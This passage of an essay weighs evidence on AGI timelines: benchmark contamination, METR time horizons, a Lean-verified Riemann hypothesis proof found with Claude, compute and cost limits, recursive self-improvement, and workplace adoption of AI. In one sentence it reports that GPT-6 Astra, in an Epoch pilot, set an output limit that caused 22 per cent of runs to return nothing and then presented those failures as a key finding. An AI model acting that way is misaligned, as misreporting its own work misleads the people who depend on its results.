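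Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe the audit behind that decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions without looking them up, a sign that test questions or answers had got into the training data, which is known as contamination.

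Bad tests make a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better. About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the set, are flawed. If correct fixes failed on all of them, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 84 per cent, and a much higher score would be a reason to suspect contamination.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to limit contamination, partly by using private company code. Leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on it when it came out in 2025, against more than 70 per cent for comparable models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the gap exists partly because the new problems are longer and harder. In April 2026, however, Anthropic reported a score of 77.8 per cent on SWE-bench Pro for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the test is public, so newer models may have seen some of its answers too.

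Contamination is hard to rule out in any test that draws on public material. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models guessed its exact wording. They were unlikely to have done this by reasoning alone, which suggests that they had seen the questions in training. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in every setting.

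A test can also lose its value without any leak. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. On Chatbot Arena, for instance, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the one that scored highest. This practice rewards luck and a pleasing style as well as ability.

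Epoch AI's recent reviews found severe problems in some common benchmarks, according to thezvi, a weekly AI newsletter. These problems are a good reason to distrust small differences between scores, but they cannot explain a rise from near zero to near the maximum on several tests with different designs, some of which keep their questions secret.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon is harder to inflate by memorising answers, because it depends on how success changes with the length of a task. METR timed skilled people on software tasks that took them from a few seconds to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fitted a curve relating the probability of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50 per cent. Task length is measured in human working time, and the model itself may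 finish much sooner.

In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The strongest models have now reached the limit of this measure, because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, and a model that completes most of the longest ones fails too rarely for METR to estimate its horizon accurately.

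A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most work. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) how much shorter a task must be before a model can do it more reliably. Suppose that the model has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task and never recovers from a failure. This is LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, with minutes in place of tokens. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

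P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord's model predicts that an AI will complete 80 per cent of tasks that are about 0.32 times, or log₂(1/0.8), as long as the tasks it completes half the time. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person 289 minutes, so the model predicts that it should complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 93 minutes. METR's measured figure for 80 per cent success was 27 minutes.

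The model was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. It failed about one time in five on work that takes a skilled person less than half an hour. But the same measurements suggest that it does better on long tasks than a constant rate implies. For a task of about 19 hours, four times its horizon, Ord's formula gives a 6 per cent chance of success, while a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two measured points, gives about 31 per cent. These estimates have wide margins of error, particularly for long tasks.

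The most likely explanation is that length is only one of the things that make a task hard. Some short tasks contain a step the model can't do, and some long ones consist of many steps that are easy for it. If so, breaking work into smaller pieces won't reliably prevent failures, and an employer can't tell from the horizon whether a model will complete a particular half-hour job. The horizons have still grown quickly, including the 80 per cent version.

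### A proof that nobody could have memorised

Open problems in mathematics avoid the worst faults of benchmarks, because there is no known answer to leak and software can check a proof regardless of how persuasive it sounds. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which thin out among larger numbers but appear at irregular intervals. A formula estimates how many there are below any given number, and the true count wanders above and below the estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of this wandering to the zeta function, written ζ(s), which takes in a complex number s and returns another. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* compares complex numbers to points on a flat map. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so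 on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on one vertical line:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

If this is true, the primes differ from the estimate as little as possible. Mathematicians had checked trillions of zeros by computer and found them all on the line, but there are infinitely many zeros.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

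Such a check can still mislead if the code proves something other than the famous problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued the next day, addressed this risk. Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had examined. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and the communities declared "full confidence" in it.

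Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reported that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions. He used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, but the results came from the proof checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. Sutherland also notes that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis Alpöge announced covers only the version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

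### What Claude did and what people did

The division of labour is harder to establish, because the evidence for it is Alpöge's own account and he works for the company that made the model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes his note at length. According to these extracts, Alpöge chose the line of attack, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, which is how many times over a function equals zero at a point. Calculus provides a way to handle multiplicity, but whole numbers have no direct equivalent. Alpöge had a substitute that worked in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude towards the full version.

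Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" there. The substitute required a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which partly filled the role of multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X steps. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". An attempt to write out the proof in ordinary language produced more than 250,000 pages.

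*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* article that contrasts the months of expert guidance Alpöge gave Claude with the hundreds of results OpenAI published in October, most of which came from one prompt each. In August, Anthropic had described Claude's failed attempt at the hypothesis, which accidentally produced a related result. Scientific American reported at the time, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

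On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof, at about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reported the next day that it had passed every check, including those by six different kernels (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. Its second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove, so it is still far from a readable proof.

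There is little doubt, then, that the theorem is true, but nobody can yet fully explain why. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement because of its rules. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a solution must appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers awarding the prize.

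### Which sceptical claims survive?

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several criticisms from mathematicians who accept the result but dislike its form. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why something is true, which the proof doesn't explain. His complaint concerns the proof's value to mathematicians, so it has little bearing on what Claude can do. Steven Strogatz of Cornell called Alpöge "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". This comparison is relevant to Claude's abilities, because a novice with the same model might have got nowhere.

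When Elon Musk said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun asked why such a system still can't learn to drive as a teenager does, according to NDTV. That is a fair answer to Musk, but the proof is still evidence against LeCun's 2024 claim that language models are not good for reasoning or mathematics, unless a model working with a proof checker no longer counts as a language model.

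The result also shows that models can do more than recall what they have read. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in October that models do well on benchmarks because their training data contain much of the material used for scoring. This may be true of some benchmarks, but it can't explain a proof that did not yet exist. A defender could reply that the methods used in the proof did exist. The mathematician Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the argument appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. But human mathematicians also build on published work, and they had failed to combine it in this way. If recombining known methods is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then being able only to recombine them is not much of a limit.

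People had named this problem for decades as a test of very advanced AI, so a sceptic also cannot easily say that the company picked one that happened to suit its model. According to thezvi, Terence Tao had said about five weeks earlier that the problem needed something beyond current AI and might take until 2050.

The proof does not answer the objection about reliability, because a checker lets an unreliable system produce a reliable result. If a model finds a valid argument once in a hundred attempts, the probability that it will succeed at least once in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent, and Lean will identify the attempt that worked. A lawyer who received 500 draft contracts, of which five were sound, would have no such tool for finding them. The proof is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude would get an ordinary task right the first time.

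Chollet's question about efficiency also remains open. Claude trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime and then had months of expert help. His formula counts both as experience, so Claude might still score modestly for intelligence despite its extraordinary result.

The proof doesn't show whether the ability extends beyond mathematics and programming, which is the question that matters most for AGI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus and his co-authors had already mentioned correct solutions to open mathematical problems in their reply to Chen's group, and denied that success on individual tasks amounts to general intelligence. The Riemann proof is a much greater achievement than those solutions,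 but it still comes from a single field.

People also chose the question, which Riemann posed in 1859, and generations of mathematicians developed the theories that the proof uses. Inventing a fruitful theory is a different skill from solving a stated problem, and the evidence that AI can invent one is weaker. In early December thezvi mentioned an OpenAI mathematics paper that might be an example of AI doing so, but critics say the paper should have cited earlier work, which would make its theory less new than it looked.

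## Could progress slow before AGI arrives?

Some sceptics accept that AI has improved quickly but doubt that it can keep improving at this rate. The companies behind the recent test scores and proofs have used far more computing power each year than the year before. If those increases stop before AGI arrives, progress could slow sharply even if the method is sound.

### What the growth has cost

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the inputs to AI have grown. The computing power (compute) used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and staff numbers at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the electrical power needed for the largest training runs was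 doubling every year. Training compute has been growing faster than the stock of chips, which can continue only while companies devote a larger share of their chips to each run or let the runs last longer.

Money may run out sooner. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Four more years at that rate would bring the figure for 2030 to

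$725 billion × 1.77^4 ≈ $7.1 trillion

For comparison, Erdil (2025) estimates in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that American wages for jobs that could be done from home total about $7.4 trillion a year. Four companies are unlikely to find that much money unless AI is earning a large part of it by then.

If spending stopped growing, companies would still add a huge number of chips every year, but steady progress has required compute to keep multiplying. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Adding the same number of chips each year would therefore bring less and less improvement.

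Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long slower growth in compute could delay progress. They assume that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. Since compute and METR's time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grew half as fast, horizons would take twice as long to double. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they find that models would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued. However, their model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips.

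Local opposition is another possible limit. *The Economist*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, counted at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, which is small compared with the $725 billion of spending planned for a single year.

### Costlier training and costlier answers

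Toby Ord argues that recent gains have also come from less efficient kinds of training. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but a model practising mathematics through reinforcement learning may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Reasoning models also cost more to run because they write so much before they answer. Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

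How much this matters depends on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that it falls to a third each year. In 2026 one of them, Anson Ho, estimated that it falls to a tenth each year, counting improvements at every stage of training. A thousandfold reduction takes a little over six years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

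Those savings make it cheap to match what the best model could do last year, but the next model is still expensive because companies have put the savings into larger training runs. Ord's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect slower progress at the frontier than to expect AI to stay expensive.

### Twenty years to automate remote work

In April 2025, Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made one of the most detailed cases for a long wait. He was forecasting the full automation of remote work, and gave it an even chance of happening within about 20 years and a 30 per cent chance within ten.

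He starts from revenue because no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work. People worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year in jobs they could do remotely, and he treats this as the revenue AI would need to reach. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years.

But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. Nvidia's annualised revenue had also been growing by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion a quarter, since early 2023. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by 30 per cent with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant rate.

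Nvidia has not slowed so far. Fortune reported that its revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than twice the figure a year earlier. Over that year, it added about $50 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. If annualised revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion around the start of 2032, about the date projected from the trend without a slowdown.

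Nvidia's revenue is an odd measure of automation, though. It reflects what investors expect from AI as well as what AI already does, and AI companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money. AI could also do all remote work without bringing in $20 trillion, because competition might push the price of the work far below the wages people now earn for it.

Erdil also thinks that people underestimate how much computing power AI workers will need. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but he estimated that they are less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question on the web. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. He expects the advantage to shrink further as AI takes on tasks that better suit the human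 brain.

Erdil therefore compares the computing power of the world's chips with that of human brains. In late 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform a total of about 4 × 10^21 operations a second. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^15, so the chips matched about four million brains. He calculates that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This date also depends on a slowdown, because the chips' total capacity would match eight billion brains in 2031 if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

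His best evidence against a sudden jump is that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, roughly the world's average output per person. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release, even though the models had become far more capable.

### Have chips stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the limit is much closer. His December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* starts from the fact that a chip has to move data as well as calculate. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient but help less with moving data, because a larger memory extends further from the parts that calculate and takes longer to reach. A manufacturer could easily fit more calculating units on a chip, but they would sit idle until data arrived.

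According to Dettmers, the performance per dollar of AI chips stopped improving much around 2018, and manufacturers have since relied on improvements that work only once, such as storing each number in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 lets a chip move eight times as many numbers in the same time, but there are hardly any bits left to remove. He expected better ways of connecting chips within data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. While chips were improving exponentially, companies could get steady progress at a steady cost. Without those improvements, the cost of steady progress grows exponentially, so he expected scaling to continue for only one or perhaps two more years.

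One of those years has now passed. His suggestion that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau is hard to maintain after the results of 2026. Erdil, who is also sceptical of short timelines, disagrees with him about hardware and assumes that chips will keep getting cheaper for 20 years.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's research on low-level software for AI chips. Fu argues that developers use today's chips far below their capacity and that designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain. That would help considerably, but training compute has recently been growing tenfold about every 18 months. If chips really have stopped improving, Fu's gain would mostly delay the problem.

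The title of Dettmers's essay also claims more than his hardware argument supports. If scaling becomes too expensive, AGI may take longer, but someone could still find a method that needs less compute. His conclusion depends partly on his definition of AGI, which requires it to do physical work as well. He thinks the data needed to train robots for this cost too much to collect.

In an earlier comment, written as a PhD student, tim_dettmers argued that the brain fits in far more computation than any classical computer we could ever design, while using only about 20 watts. A data centre doesn't have to be so compact or efficient. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, so it could be a million times less efficient than a brain and still match the computation of 50 brains.

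Dettmers was still defending the hardware argument against Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026. That month he also published a guide urging people to use AI agents. In it, he disclosed that AI had written more than 95 per cent of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. He sees no conflict, because he expects AI to be very useful without becoming AGI.

### When AI does the research

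The main reason to doubt all these forecasts is that AI may take over AI research. Better models would find better training methods, which would produce better models, so progress could accelerate even if companies stopped buying chips.

Some company leaders say recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, has begun. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who thinks "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that such self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks worth a few days of a researcher's time, while people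 still set the priorities.

These statements are hard to assess because people mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". In a note on METR's website (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others use it only if progress becomes faster than exponential, or if the research needs no people. The loop has clearly started in the weakest sense, but that is weak evidence about how soon AGI will arrive.

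Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives a rough idea of how far the company has automated its AI research. The company says that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of that research, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Suppose that AI does a share p of the research in no time at all. The rest still takes 1 − p of the original time, so

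Speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

With p = 0.26, the research runs only 1.35 times as fast. This assumes that the index measures shares of time, the steps follow one another, and the remaining steps take as long as before. It also assumes that researchers do the same work as before, which is doubtful. If some steps took almost no time, a lab would probably try more ideas. Claude also helps with work it does not lead.

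The formula still shows how much the unautomated steps limit the speed-up. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Under the formula, automating exactly half would only double the speed of research, and a tenfold speed-up would require automating 90 per cent.

Experiments may be the hardest step to shorten. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An AI that has ten times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. This is one reason Erdil doubts that software alone will suddenly accelerate progress. He also thinks that a researcher's job is much messier than writing code, and that many improvements to algorithms work only in very large models, so they would help little if compute stopped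 growing. Erdil admits that these arguments "are not very strong". He gave a 10 per cent chance that, at some point within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

There is little sign of such an acceleration yet. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, and the technology writer Ramez Naam concluded in September that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. Anthropic's models did improve quickly in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and then Claude Mythos appeared within a few months. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warns that Mythos is a single data point and that its results may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain.

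The pace of progress alone can't show whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-amplification can begin before anyone can see an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without it.

### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model it would if

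r × x × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in the efficiency of algorithms from 1 per cent more research effort. They set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The number 6.5 comes from the relationship between compute and Epoch AI's index, and means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The unknown, x, is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point.

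The threshold for x is about 15 per cent. At that value, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1 per cent and produces another 1 per cent gain. If x is lower, each gain leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

To estimate x, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points over that period, so productivity rose by about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. They think that the staff probably overestimated their gains, but that x has been rising. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

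The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already exceed. But technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2 to 4 per cent a point, which is below both thresholds. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research.

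Even a loop that passes the threshold may weaken quickly. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, but it can't get much cheaper unless the other process does too. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say the evidence for such obstacles is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also co-wrote the forecast of a seven-year delay, which assumed that no such acceleration would happen.

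An acceleration might also be limited to work that software can check, so Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid acceleration is more likely in programming and mathematics than across the whole economy, at least at first. They suggest it might spread if a system that is good only at improving algorithms discovered an efficient method of continual learning. Models that used this method could then learn the jobs for which no training data exist.

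## Why does AI that passes tests not yet do most jobs?

Models that score near the maximum on many tests still do only a small part of the world's work. Sceptics often conclude that the tests exaggerate how intelligent the models are. But most new technologies have spread slowly, including some that worked well from the start, so the models may also be more capable than their use suggests.

### From invention to everyday use

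In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people will adopt and control much as they did earlier ones. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

They divide the process into four stages. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build it into a product, such as a code editor. Early adopters start using the product, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations change how they work to suit the technology.

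Different things limit the speed of each stage. Researchers can improve a method as fast as their experiments allow. A product takes longer because it has to work reliably for ordinary customers, and developers discover many of its faults only after people start using it. Adoption depends on how quickly people learn and on what a mistake would cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what AI can technically do. Adaptation tends to be slowest. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned their factories around electric power decades later.

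Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position. In May 2025 they argued in *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold of capability will have sudden effects. In September they published a guide to the original essay, which they are expanding into a book.

AI can spread quickly even if work is slow to adapt to it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. However, people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, whereas a household had to buy its first computer. Firms are adopting AI more slowly. The share that told the US Census Bureau they use it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to August 2026 reports by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Both figures count any use of AI, so a firm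 where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as one that has automated its accounts department.

### Slow organisations or weak systems?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even an excellent system would take a long time to change most jobs, so slow adoption can't show that AI lacks general ability. One hospital may turn down a good diagnostic system because its insurer won't cover it, and another may turn down a bad one because it misses tumours. Adoption statistics will look the same in both cases.

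Some evidence could show whether the limit is the systems' ability or slow organisations. Researchers can give a system a complete piece of work, with all the files it needs, and ask experts whether a client would accept the result. If they say no, slow organisations aren't to blame. Some organisations, such as the AI companies themselves, are eager to use AI, so any work they still can't hand over probably exceeds the systems' ability. Output should jump soon after a better model comes out if ability is the limit, but keep rising for years even with the same model if organisations are.

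Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 complete projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, including animated advertisements, building plans and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt files, videos that stopped early and a house that changed shape from one view to the next.

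The record was 15.8 per cent in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by 10 November, nearly twice the score of the next model. Better models account for only part of the rise since launch. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that by July the testers were giving each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts. They had also raised the budget per project from $30 to at least $50. An employer could do the same, so the new scores are a fair guide to what AI can do with such projects.

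The best model still fails most of the test's tasks even without organisational obstacles, so lack of ability is clearly part of the explanation. But this weakness is shrinking too fast to be good evidence that AGI is decades away. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. At that rate the score would pass 100 per cent in under four months, so growth must soon slow, but even at a much slower rate models could complete nearly all of the test by the end of 2027.

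A perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work, because the projects exclude contact with clients and anything whose success takes months to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) similarly argues that the tasks in this and two other tests are well defined and self-contained, whereas in most jobs part of the work is finding out what needs doing.

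To test models on work closer to a real job, Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

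A score of 65 per cent may save an employer much less than 65 per cent of the work, because somebody has to find and fix the failures. But when a model becomes reliable enough, the employer can stop checking. Epoch dropped making basic charts from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that task. The economic effects of AI could therefore lag behind its abilities and then catch up quickly. The abilities seem to grow more evenly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found gradual improvement across a broad range of text-based tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps.

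### More code, slightly more software

Programmers took up AI earlier than most workers, so its effects should appear first in their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a trial METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

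That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both margins of error include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them unaided. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The study therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger.

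In June 2025 a software company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before they go in) per engineer within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) studied 802 developers and found that the monthly average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 by April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased developers' output, measured this way, by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though these methods may understate an effect that grows with use.

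The company had nearly ideal conditions, including no limit on how much AI its developers could use, but the gain in older parts of its code was only about 12 per cent, and might have been zero, compared with 44 per cent in newer parts. Reviewers also struggled to keep up. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not later have to undo disproportionately more changes, which is reassuring but would not reveal damage that takes longer to appear. AI reviewers can also pass work that humans would reject. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent.

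More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of AI tool studied recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of newly launched apps did not increase in any of them.

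Their explanation is that programming has stages, and each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the one before. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and release it. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows why:

Output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The amount of code, C, and the human effort at the next stage, H, both start at 1. If C rises to 10 while H stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent, and even unlimited code would add no more than that.

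The shortage of code reviewers partly reflects the limits of AI, because people review code partly to catch its mistakes, though it may also reflect slow organisations. Developers at the company gained more the longer they used AI, which suggests that they needed time to adapt, but the models also improved over the same months, so the timing does not settle the question. When He and colleagues tested for jumps after new models came out, an invented release date in August 2025 produced as large an effect as the real ones.

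### Companies that want to automate themselves

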